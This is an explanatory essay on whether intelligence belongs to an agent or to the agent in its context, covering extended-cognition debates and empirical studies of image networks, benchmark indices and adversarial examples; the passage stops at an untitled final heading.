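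Adams and Aizawa think the notebook does not do what memory does, for two reasons. The first is that words on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition must involve "non-derived" content, which does not depend on any such agreement. Clark's counterexample is a person who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The meaning of the overlap is a convention, but she is clearly thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention settles what circles on paper mean, and that the picture in her head may get its meaning in some other way.

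The other reason is that memory follows psychological laws that notebooks do not. People who hear a long list tend to remember the beginning and end better than the middle, whereas a written list is equally legible throughout. Clark thinks it unwise to decide without empirical research that no science could cover both, since there might be a general theory of how systems store and retrieve information. Adams and Aizawa reply that brains and consumer electronics process information differently, which is why a brain can handle language and recognise faces while a phone or a personal computer cannot. Phones and computers can now do both, so ability is no longer good evidence that they process information differently from brains, though they may still do so.

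Whether Otto's notebook matches Inga's memory depends on how finely one describes the job. They match if the job is to hold an address and guide a walk, but not if it includes fading with time and mixing up similar items, which only Inga's memory does. The parity principle does not settle which description to use. Another defence does not require the two to be similar. Wilson and Clark's *How to Situate Cognition*, as quoted in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, describes inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". On this view, the notebook is useful to Otto partly because its entries do not fade as memories do. But a defender who takes this view can no longer argue simply that the notebook does what a memory does, and has to explain what makes two unlike things one cognitive system.

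The disagreement is mainly about actual minds. Piredda (2017) points out in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept that extended cognition is logically possible.

Rupert's embedded view explains Otto differently. Otto has a belief in his head that the notebook contains the address, along with the ability to read and a habit of looking things up. The notebook is a tool he depends on heavily. This explains everything Otto does, as well as why Twin Otto goes to 51st Street. Since both views predict the same behavior, Rupert keeps the more modest one.

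He also argues that the four features of the notebook put Clark and Chalmers in a dilemma. If Otto can ring a directory service whenever he wants someone's phone number, and always trusts the operator, the directory has the first three features. Otto would then already believe the correct number of everyone listed in it, which is absurd. Requiring the fourth feature, that he consciously accepted each number in the past, would avoid this result. But if an outside record counts as his belief only because of an earlier event in his head, the embedded view seems to describe the situation better. A defender could answer that a belief's origin doesn't determine its present location, just as a person's signature makes a contract binding on them even if the contract is kept in a filing cabinet. Even so, the directory example shows that easy access and trust are not enough to make an outside record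 a belief.

Chatbots are closer to Rupert's directory than to Otto's notebook, because a chatbot composes sentences that its user has never seen, let alone accepted, while Otto wrote his notebook's entries himself. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for creative work done with such programs, because it falls between work that a person directs from within and work that a tool merely extends. Clark, in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), sees less of a break with the past. He argues that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that we should judge the threats and promises of AI in that light. This is plausible as a description of how people work, but someone who holds the embedded view could accept nearly all of it and still call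 the chatbot an aid.

In these examples, a machine extends what a person can do. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* considers the reverse, in which people who use the internet extend what a machine can do. A simple case would be an image classifier that sends the photographs it classifies with low confidence to human workers. Barack and Jaegle offer a general test meant to answer questions like whether those workers are part of the machine's intelligence.

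### The argument from dispositions

Barack and Jaegle start from intelligence instead of belief, and they intend their conclusion to apply to people, animals and machines.

1. Intelligence is the disposition to perform tasks successfully.
2. If a system has a disposition, then some sentence of the form "if this happened to the system, it would respond like that" is true of the system as it actually is.
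3. A system therefore cannot be the very thing that prevents its own disposition from showing.
4. An agent taken by itself would be such a thing, because it cannot perform its tasks unless parts of its surroundings are present.
5. So the disposition belongs to a larger system, the agent in its context.

They call intelligence a disposition because it involves potential. A student who is good at mathematics, for example, could solve problems she has never seen. They do not identify intelligence with a particular mechanism, since two people with different brains, or a person and a neural network, might be equally intelligent at a task. The potential can be small but not zero, so a rock on a tennis court doesn't count as even a very bad tennis player.

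The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample to the link between dispositions and "if" sentences. The link looks obvious for glass, which would break if someone struck it. But suppose a live wire is fitted with a device, called a *fink*, that makes it go dead whenever something touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity, but it would not conduct if anyone connected it. Barack and Jaegle reply that we should judge the sentence by wires as they actually are, and that adding the device makes a different system. They also require only that some true "if" sentence link a stimulus to a response, and it need not be the same sentence in every situation.

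The argument uses the example of a battery, a wire and a socket to show how to find which system has a given disposition. Connected properly, the three will light a bulb screwed into the socket. No single part will do this, and neither will any pair, because a battery and a wire have nowhere to put the bulb, a battery and a socket have nothing to carry the current between them, and a wire and a socket have no source of current. Since no smaller combination has the disposition, it belongs to the whole.

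Barack and Jaegle turn this into a test. They call a system an *autofink* if it supposedly has a disposition but itself prevents the disposition from showing. If the battery alone were disposed to light bulbs, it would light a bulb when given one. But without wire or a socket it would not, so either the battery lacks the disposition or someone has picked out the wrong system. Barack and Jaegle hold that a fink need not act, which is their reply to the possible objection that a lone battery does nothing to prevent the bulb from lighting. For example, someone who tends to stay awake after coffee will not stay awake without enough oxygen, although the missing oxygen does nothing.

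### Three people finding their way

Barack and Jaegle then apply the test to three people with Alzheimer's disease, two of them in Manhattan. Their Otto, unlike the original, has no notebook. He tries to get from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum of Art by turning at random while avoiding the traffic and the East River. He takes wrong turns and doubles back, but eventually gets there because Manhattan's streets form a regular grid. Notto makes the same kind of journey with a notebook and arrives sooner and more reliably. If he lost the notebook, he would do no better than Otto.

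Wotto is hiking in the woods when he loses his phone. He wants to get back to his car, but he has no streets to follow and cannot use the trees or the sun to find his way. He wanders and never finds the car.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that Otto's ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan, and that the notebook is part of the system in Notto's case. Comparing Otto with Notto clearly shows causal dependence, because only the notebook differs. Comparing Otto with Wotto gives slightly weaker evidence, because their destinations differ as well as their surroundings, and one car in a wood may be harder to find than a large museum. Still, a street grid plausibly helps a forgetful walker by limiting where he can go.

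Otto's ability depends on Manhattan, but it is doubtful that the ability therefore belongs to a system that includes Manhattan. Barack and Jaegle first say that Otto passes the test because "if Otto were to be placed in Manhattan, Otto would navigate", which treats Manhattan as a place where Otto is put. Later they say that Otto without Manhattan fails the test, which treats Manhattan as part of the system that has the ability. If we may put Manhattan in the "if" clause, Otto alone has the disposition, even when he is in the woods. Wotto may have it too, since he might well reach the museum if someone put him down in Manhattan.

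We already treat glass this way, calling it fragile even when it is packed so well that a hammer would not break it. Barack and Jaegle's lamp involves the same choice. They count the battery, wire and socket as the system and treat the arrival of the bulb as the stimulus, although the system cannot light anything without a bulb. Someone could equally treat the arrival of a wire and a socket as the stimulus and say that the battery is disposed to light a bulb when connected in this way. The argument needs a reason to put the bulb on one side of the line and the street grid on the other, and the autofink test does not provide one.

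The same choice arises for the office robot. The network by itself would probably label a photograph from the first building correctly if it received one, so it passes the test as long as the photograph counts as a stimulus.

One possible reason for treating the grid differently from a hammer is that the grid's influence lasts longer. The hammer starts the breaking, but the structure of the glass largely determines what happens next. The grid limits Otto's choices at every corner until he arrives. Beer's agent depends even more on continuous exchange with the falling object. This is a good reason to study agent and environment together, but as Adams and Aizawa would say, close and continuous interaction does not by itself make two things one system. Barack and Jaegle seem relaxed about where the boundary goes, saying in a footnote that they are "sanguine" about simply identifying the agent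 with what they call the agent-in-context. It is hard to see how their conclusion can then be the deep metaphysical claim they say it is, since someone could accept all the same facts about Otto and draw the boundary differently.

### What the larger system includes

Even if the ability belongs to something larger than the agent, it is unclear how much larger. Barack and Jaegle call this the problem of external grounds and illustrate it with the plant that needs carbon dioxide. Their answer, the *specificity condition*, excludes from the system anything the agent needs for every type of task. It therefore excludes the air Otto breathes but includes the street grid, which he needs only for navigating.

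The condition gives a strange result for the original Otto. He takes his notebook everywhere and uses it for appointments, addresses and names. Because he needs it for all these tasks, the condition seems to place it outside the system, along with the air. If he used it only to find museums, it would be inside. But Clark and Chalmers treat his constant reliance on the notebook as a main reason to count it as part of his mind. The two theories therefore disagree about the example they both start from, and the disagreement grows as Otto relies more on his notebook.

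The plant example is also a problem for the condition. A plant can take up water or bend towards a window for some time without carbon dioxide, so the gas is fairly specific to producing oxygen. If we treat the plant's activities like tasks, the condition makes carbon dioxide part of the system, which is the result it was meant to avoid. Barack and Jaegle could reply that the condition applies only to agents performing tasks and that a plant is not an agent, but then it would not explain why carbon dioxide is outside the plant.

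The agent is also present in every task, so the condition would exclude it too. Barack and Jaegle make an exception for the agent because the question of what else to include already assumes one. This is reasonable, but they then need some prior way to tell where the agent ends. For a language model, that means deciding whether the agent is the network alone or the network with the software that feeds it text and stores its notes. If it is the network alone, a calculator program that it uses only for arithmetic might be part of the larger system, while a memory file that it consults for every task would not. Barack and Jaegle claim only that their two conditions cover a range of central cases, but a notebook or memory file that an agent uses for everything is surely one of those.

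### Comparing agents from different worlds

Barack and Jaegle call the lack of any single ranking of agents *incommensurability*. They illustrate it with Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who lives in the year 3000 and makes tool parts by pushing buttons. Fred has spent years learning a difficult craft and has improved it. George is often inattentive, and his machines keep working anyway. But George produces more and better tools than Fred and would do better on a modern aptitude test, since Fred cannot read.

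Barack and Jaegle warn against assuming that Fred's talents would serve him equally well in George's world. Fred succeeded partly because he could put up with a long, submissive apprenticeship and had very good control of his hands, and these abilities might be worth little in a city run by robots. So imagining that both men grow up in George's world, where Fred might end up running the company, doesn't settle the matter.

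This is a good argument against inferring a person's ability directly from his output, but it does not show that the two men can't be compared. If we could raise many people like each of them in many different worlds, one group might do better in nearly all of them. Whether it would is an empirical question, which we can't answer from the definition of intelligence.

We also need to know how much can change before we have a new agent-in-context. If every change counts, Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening are different systems, and we cannot compare even those two. Barack and Jaegle answer with the equation for a straight line, *y* = *mx* + *b*. Changing *x* moves us along the same line, while changing *m* gives a different line. They think that some features of a context are like *x* and others like *m*, but do not say which. If the light in an office building is like *x*, one system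 performs well on bright days and badly on dark ones. If it is like *m*, the same test results come from two systems, one good and one bad.

Barack and Jaegle also claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in the strict sense is impossible". They consider the objection that someone might build a machine that beats the smartest human at every task people do today. They reply that such a machine would change the context because people could then use it, so comparing it with people as they are today would be unfair. But cars are still faster than runners, even though a person with a car can travel as fast as the car. We can ask whether the machine does better than people who don't have access to it, just as we can compare Notto with and without his notebook.

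Barack and Jaegle can fairly reject only the idea of a machine that is good at every possible task in every possible context. They later call truly general AI incoherent unless someone qualifies the word "general". People who predict AGI usually do qualify it. They may mean, for example, a machine that can do most of the work people now do at computers. The argument gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

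### Test scores that rise together

A language model's scores on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, tend to rise together. Models that do better on difficult science questions usually also do better at competition mathematics and at repairing software. We might not expect this if abilities were specific to each task and context. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores more than a century ago, and Charles Spearman used the letter *g* for the general factor that he thought explained it. Barack and Jaegle reply that *g* measures only how well people do on tests in classroom-like settings.

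The research organisation Epoch AI makes use of the pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model gets a capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which sets how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is

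σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the function from Beer's equations that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose one model has a capability of 2, another has a capability of 1, and every slope is 1. The formula gives them expected scores of 73% and 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 1, and 27% and 12% on a benchmark of difficulty 3. The gap changes, but as long as the slopes are positive, the model with the higher *C* has the higher expected score on every benchmark.

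So the index assumes that one number is enough to rank the models. No choice of values could reproduce the table from the start of this report, in which Network A wins indoors and Network B wins outdoors, and at least part of that reversal would count as error under the formula. If such reversals were large and common among language models, the formula would fit their scores badly. It fits them fairly well, which is evidence that much of the difference between current models is general. Some reversals remain. The clearest pattern Epoch's analysts found beyond the general one was that Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at tasks that involve acting through software and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

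The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, most of which test work with text, code and mathematics. It provides little evidence of whether a model could guide a robot through a kitchen. The scores also reflect the particular software each model runs in, which can greatly affect the results.

The common factor in models' scores may not be a single ability inside each network. Companies that train models with more computing power and better data tend to improve them at many things at once, and they aim for much the same kinds of work. The scores would therefore rise together even if the skills had little in common inside the network. A specialised program such as Stockfish would break the pattern, because it beats every language model at chess but cannot answer science questions.

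Barack and Jaegle can reply that a large collection of tests is just one more particular task. This is correct, but it does not explain why scores on some benchmarks help predict the score on another that nobody has run yet. They allow that a test can have an empirical connection with performance elsewhere, but never a necessary one. Their remaining claim, that no ranking holds for every possible agent, task and context, is true, but people can still rank today's language models for office work. A company choosing between two models for such work can probably rely on the index if their scores are far apart, but it should test both on its own tasks if the scores are close.

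## Image recognition across changing scenes, cameras and tests

Because nobody can trace a large vision network's behaviour step by step, researchers keep the network fixed, change the picture in a controlled way and record the effect on the output. Some vary two factors at once to see whether they interact.

### An elephant in the living room

An object detector is a network that draws boxes around the things in a photograph and labels each one. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, ran a leading detector on a photograph of a living room. They then cut an elephant out of another photograph, pasted it into the room and moved it from place to place. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Its results for other objects changed too, even for some that the elephant did not overlap. It no longer detected a cup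 and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

To measure how common this was, they repeated the procedure with 29 images, moving the pasted object five pixels at a time. At each position, they compared the detector's boxes with those from the original photograph, leaving out the pasted object's own box. The score is 1 if every original box reappears in the same place with the same label, and 0.75 if one of four original boxes disappears while the other three stay unchanged. A position counts as affected if its score falls below a chosen threshold, so losing one object in four counts at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.7.

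| Share of positions affected | Threshold 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All positions | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

Much of the effect comes from the pasted object covering other things, which would make them harder for a person to recognize too. The second row is more surprising, although at the strictest threshold even a very slight shift in a box counts as a change.

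A test on a half-hidden cat suggests how distant pixels affect an object's label. The detector had labelled the cat a zebra, and it still did when Rosenfeld and colleagues blanked out everything outside the cat's box. When they also blanked out everything inside the box that was not cat, the label became "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog", although the cat's own pixels had not changed. The network had mixed information from neighbouring regions into its description of the cat, and they suspect that this mixing causes most of the errors they found.

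Pasting leaves sharp edges that ordinary photographs lack, and these may have caused some of the errors. The strange pairing of elephant and sofa probably does not explain all the rest, because similar errors occurred when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph. In one of these pictures, the system identified a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. The mistake comes from using nearby objects as clues, which usually helps because a small, unclear object near a television often is a remote control.

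### Breaking the usual associations

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to remove such cues from a whole test set. They paid people to photograph objects with a phone app, using randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a network can't do well by, for example, relying on white walls to recognize fire extinguishers. ObjectNet contains 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, the collection most researchers used for training and testing. Networks that had done well on older tests showed a 40–45% drop in performance on ObjectNet.

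Part of the drop in accuracy came from the environment, meaning the changed backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and part came from the task, meaning what counted as a correct answer. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis by Ali Borji, points out that Barbu and colleagues gave the networks whole cluttered scenes. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that an ImageNet picture often shows one isolated object, while an ObjectNet picture shows several. If a teapot stands on a table and the network outputs "table", the test marks a true answer wrong. Borji found that cropping each picture to the intended object recovered some of the lost accuracy, though the networks still did far worse than on ImageNet.

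Later networks did much better on ObjectNet. In 2021, OpenAI tested CLIP, a network it had trained on 400 million captioned images, against an older network called ResNet-101. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. No one could have predicted this difference of about 40 points in people's homes from the ImageNet scores alone. By 2022, networks from Google scored above 80% on ObjectNet. Developers of the newest general-purpose models rarely publish ObjectNet scores, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap those models have closed.

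*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) separated the effect of rotation from that of background by rendering computer models of objects against plain grey, each in 180 random orientations. Across 38 networks, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% from the upright view, but only by 14.5% for the best network, which was trained on about 300 million images. Accuracy fell further for every network when an object's size changed as well as its orientation.

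*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) compared people with networks, including models that handle both pictures and text. Each object appeared upright, in a rotated view that a network called EfficientNet had labelled correctly, and in a rotated view that it had labelled incorrectly. Using pictures that EfficientNet got wrong is unfair to networks, because similar networks may well get them wrong too, so the researchers also compared people and networks on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right. People did very well on unusual poses. Most of the networks did much worse, but Google's Gemini 1.5 was nearly unaffected. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy dropped to about the level of the networks, so human skill at this task also depends on viewing time, which the experimenter sets. Outside the laboratory, people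 can also walk round an object they don't recognize.

To learn how conditions combine, a researcher has to *cross* them, or test every level of one with every level of the others. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object* (2015) describes a dataset of toy vehicles and other objects photographed on a turntable, with 8 rotations, 11 cameras, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings. That makes 8 × 11 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 pictures of each object on each background. Collections of ordinary photographs lack most of these combinations, because few people photograph a bus from above in poor light.

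In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), researchers trained networks on some combinations of object category and viewpoint, then tested them on the rest. Some of the datasets had 81 combinations, from nine categories and nine viewpoints. Networks trained on more combinations did better on the new ones, even when the total number of training pictures stayed the same. So a network's ability to recognize a category from a new viewpoint depends partly on how varied its training environment was, and the effect of that variety remains in the weights when the environment changes.

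### Faces, focus and algorithms

In the 2000s, researchers from Colorado State University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured such combined effects for face recognition. The programs they studied were older than today's deep networks, but the statistical problem is the same. Each program compared two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. The researchers could not assign people an age or a hairstyle at random, so they recorded many features of the people and pictures and fitted a *mixed model*. A simplified version, with focus as the only feature, is:

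log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *m* + *a* + *b*·focus + *c*·focus + *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the program correctly matches two pictures of the same person, and *m* is a starting level. *a* is how much better or worse this program is than the average one, and *b* is the average effect of focus. The interaction, *c*, is how much more or less focus matters for this program than for the average one, so its value differs between programs. The last term, *u*, adjusts for the person in the pictures. Some people are hard for every program to match, and without *u*, such a person who happened to appear in many blurred pictures would make blur look worse than it is.

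Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, in *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance*, applied this method to three programs, using features that included gender, age, expression, image resolution and focus. They found the effects were "strong and algorithm specific". A follow-up, *FRVT 2006* by Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2010), compared carefully lit portraits with pictures taken in hallways and outdoors. A change in one feature, edge density (roughly the amount of sharp contrast in the face), could move the estimated probability of a correct match from about 0.15 to 0.85. But the effect differed between programs, and between indoor and outdoor pictures.

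The same passport photograph may be good for one program and poor for another, which makes it hard to set a general standard for passport photographs. A picture's quality depends on the program that will process it, much as a network's score depends on the pictures it is tested on.

### One analysis of variance in full

The usual tool for a crossed experiment is the *analysis of variance*. It divides the variation in a set of scores into a part for each main effect, a part for each interaction and a remainder, and tests whether each part is larger than chance would explain.

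In *Unified Dynamic Scanpath Predictors Outperform Individually Trained Neural Models*, Abawi, Fu and Wermter (2024) built networks that predict where a particular person will look next in a video of people talking. Such a network could give a robot more natural eye movements. Their two architectures, integration and fusion, combine information about faces, sound and earlier glances in different ways. They used two datasets, FindWho, which has 65 videos and 39 viewers, and MVVA, which has 300 videos and 33 viewers with usable data. They trained a separate network for each viewer in each architecture.

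The output is a map of how likely each point on the screen is to attract the viewer's eyes. One score, AUCJ, measures how well the map ranks the point where the viewer looked above other points, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The other, NSS, measures how many standard deviations the map's value at that point is above the map's average.

| Score | Dataset | Integration | Fusion | Integration's lead |
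| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUCJ | FindWho | 0.962 | 0.963 | −0.001 |
| AUCJ | MVVA | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.004 |
| NSS | FindWho | 1.488 | 1.467 | 0.021 |
| NSS | MVVA | 1.383 | 1.353 | 0.030 |

The interaction contrast is 0.004 − (−0.001) = 0.005 for AUCJ and 0.030 − 0.021 = 0.009 for NSS. The scores have different units, so these numbers cannot be compared directly. The analysis compares each with the variation between viewers by calculating

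*F* = (variation due to the effect ÷ its degrees of freedom) / (remaining variation ÷ its degrees of freedom)

Degrees of freedom count how many independent numbers go into each part. An interaction between two factors with two levels each has (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1 degree of freedom. The remainder has 68, which implies 70 viewers, although the datasets have 72 in total.

For AUCJ, the interaction has *F*(1,68) = 11.08. If there were no interaction, an *F* at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. For NSS, *F*(1,68) = 0.19, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about two times in three. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that here equals *F*/(*F* + 68), is 0.14 for AUCJ and 0.003 for NSS. The interaction therefore accounts for 14% of the AUCJ variation left after the main effects are set aside, and almost none of the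 corresponding NSS variation.

The dataset had a main effect on both scores, with FindWho easier to predict (*F* = 7.04 for AUCJ and 11.79 for NSS). In follow-up comparisons on AUCJ, integration was reliably better than fusion on MVVA, while fusion's tiny lead on FindWho could easily be chance. The interaction therefore reflects integration losing its lead on FindWho, and there is no good evidence that fusion is better there.

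Abawi and colleagues also scored the same networks against where all the other viewers had looked. The pattern reversed, with architecture and dataset interacting on NSS (*F* = 6.79) but showing no appreciable interaction on AUCJ (*F* = 1.32). Whether they interact therefore depends on the prediction's target and the metric, which are both parts of the task.

In this experiment, unlike the one with the pasted elephant, each network was trained on the same dataset it was later tested on, so changing the dataset also changed the weights. The result shows that the better architecture can depend on the data, but not how a single trained network would behave if moved from one set of videos to the other.

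### A case with no clear interaction

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that take in both pictures and text could judge where an object's centre of mass lies, which way a loaded lever will tip, and what happens to an object when someone whips away the paper beneath it. The analysis covers 22 models, with three scores each, and groups them by whether they were open or closed and whether their makers designed them for step-by-step reasoning or for chat.

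| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | *F* | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | 1,279 | 3 | 3.10 | 0.034 |
| Task | 4,922 | 2 | 17.87 | below 0.001 |
| Category × task | 1,108 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.255 |
| Remainder | 7,438 | 54 | | |

Accuracy depended heavily on the task, averaging about 61% on the paper problem, 48% on the lever and 40% on centre of mass. The order of difficulty was the same for every category, and the interaction between category and task was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.255).

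This is weaker evidence of no interaction than it seems. The analysis treats a model's three scores as if they came from unrelated models, which can distort the test. All the lever problems used simulated scenes and all the paper problems used real ones, so the task effect may partly reflect this difference. The remaining half of the total variation includes all the differences between models of the same category, so two models in a category could react to a change in opposite ways without changing the category's average.

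Something like this happened when Mak and colleagues compared individual models on real videos of hanging objects and on matching simulations.

| Centre of mass, % correct | Real videos | Simulated videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55 | 57.5 |

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, leads by 15 points on the real videos and trails by 22.5 on the simulated ones, an interaction contrast of 37.5 points. Mak and colleagues suggest that closed models like GPT-5 learned mostly from pictures that resemble real tabletops. Luck may have exaggerated the reversal, because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which fits 40 questions in each setting, and a striking pair is easy to find among nine models. A more dramatic result in the same comparison is less trustworthy, because DeepSeek-R1 appears to gain 12.5 points in simulation, from 25% to 37.5%, but the paper elsewhere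 reports its score on the centre-of-mass problems as 48%.

### Dividing the credit

GPT-5 scores 70% on real videos, and DeepSeek-VL2 scores 57.5% on simulated ones. How much of this 12.5-point drop is due to the model and how much to the videos depends on which is changed first. Replacing GPT-5 with DeepSeek-VL2 on the real videos lowers the score by 15 points, and switching to simulated videos then raises it by 2.5. Switching GPT-5 to simulated videos first lowers the score by 35 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek-VL2 then raises it by 22.5. The change of model therefore lowers the score in one order and raises it in the other, and there is no fact about which change really comes first.

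The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), where he attacked attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. In his example, if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can divide the credit by counting the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't measure how much of the wall each of them built.

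Lewontin also pointed out that an analysis of variance describes only the conditions in the experiment. Average scores depend on the mixture of test videos. DeepSeek-VL2 leads GPT-5 by 3.75 points if half the videos are simulated, but GPT-5 leads by 11.25 points if only a tenth are. A finding that "the network explains 60% of the variance" therefore depends on the mixture of test pictures as well as on the networks.

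If the network and the building do not interact, a difference between two scores can be divided between them. For example, if one network scores 20 points higher than another in every building, the network accounts for 20 points of any gap between their scores, whether one changes the network or the building first. A single score still can't be divided this way. If a network scores 90% in an office, we can't credit 60 points to the network and 30 to the office, because there would be no score without both the network and the pictures. An interaction makes this problem obvious, but the problem also arises without one, as in Lewontin's example of the wall.

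### Interactions that disappear

Some interactions depend on the units used to measure accuracy. Suppose a cheap camera lowers one network's accuracy from 90% to 81% and another's from 50% to 45%. The first network loses 9 points and the second loses 5, so there is an interaction in points, and the first network seems more sensitive to the camera. But each network keeps nine-tenths of its correct answers, so the interaction is zero in ratios or logarithms.

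The better network may lose more points simply because it had more correct answers to lose. If the camera ruins one picture in ten at random and neither network can label a ruined picture, each will lose a tenth of its correct answers. The better network's larger drop would then not be evidence of a special weakness.

The result depends on the unit of measurement. The first network's error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, while the second's rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. The face recognition studies used the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the first network's performance also falls more on that scale. The number of errors matters to someone who has to correct the wrong labels by hand, but ratios may be more informative for studying what the camera does to a picture. A claim that network and surroundings interact is therefore incomplete without the scale.

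A reversal in ranking is more robust because it holds in any units that keep higher scores higher. GPT-5 does better than DeepSeek-VL2 on the real videos and worse on the simulated ones, whether scores are compared in points, ratios or odds. The reversal between Network A and Network B at the start of the report also holds in any such units. The gaze networks' AUCJ interaction may depend on the units, because the networks' order did not reliably change.

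Even a reversal supports only causal dependence, so it does not show that the scene is part of a network's intelligence.

### Images that fool networks but not people

An *adversarial image* is one whose pixels someone has altered to make a network mislabel it. The changes are often too slight for people to notice, unlike those in the experiments so far. In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after someone adds faint noise to it. Many researchers thought this was simply a defect, perhaps caused by networks memorising random details of their training pictures.

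Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. In a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if it tends to go with the right label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every picture. They proposed that ordinary photographs are full of features that are useful but not robust, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

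They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, a dog for example, and picked another class, such as "cat".
3. They altered the pixels slightly until the network labelled the dog "cat".
4. They stored the altered picture under "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
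5. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3%, whereas it should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing, if the alterations had been meaningless noise. In a harder version, all images of a class were given the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would call every real dog a cat and be marked wrong. The new network still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for one trained normally. On a simplified version of ImageNet, networks trained on the two altered datasets scored 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for one trained normally.

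So the tiny alterations carried information about what cats look like in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial images are largely a human-centred phenomenon, because people decide that whiskers are a proper reason to say "cat" and a faint pattern is not.

The researchers who ran the experiment acknowledge that it does not cover all adversarial images. Preetum Nakkiran made some from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one particular set of weights, and distinguishes them from images that exploit features in the data. Such a bug is as strong a candidate as any for a property of the network itself.

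Researchers also disagree about what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are linked to small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that the patterns lose most of their usefulness when networks learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of unlabeled pictures, while ordinary visible features remain useful.

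### Buckner's artifacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that "bug" and "feature" leave out a third possibility. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he suggests that some of these patterns are *artifacts*, which arise when a particular kind of network processes a particular kind of data. He compares them with lens flares, the bright spots and streaks that sunlight and a camera's lens together produce in a photograph. The streaks are not in the sky, but they depend on the sun's position, so one can use them to work out where the sun was.

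On this account, a network could use an artifact to predict labels quite successfully without detecting any property of cats. The same problem arises in science. If a network predicts how proteins fold from a pattern no human can interpret, biologists need to know whether the pattern is a property of proteins that people cannot perceive or an artifact like a lens flare. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artifacts to tell the two apart, as photographers and astronomers have learned to do with their instruments.

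The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits this proposal but does not establish it. The patterns helped new networks label unaltered photographs, and networks of different designs could learn from them, so they are not quirks of one set of weights. Buckner can accept this, since different cameras also produce similar flares if their lenses work in similar ways. A test would have to change the kind of lens, and the 2023 study does roughly that by changing how the networks learn. The patterns became less useful, which one would expect if many of them were artifacts, but also if they were really in the photographs and networks trained in the other ways did not pick them up.

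If Buckner is right, some of a network's accuracy comes from patterns that we cannot assign to the network or to the pictures alone.

### Does the network believe it is a cat?

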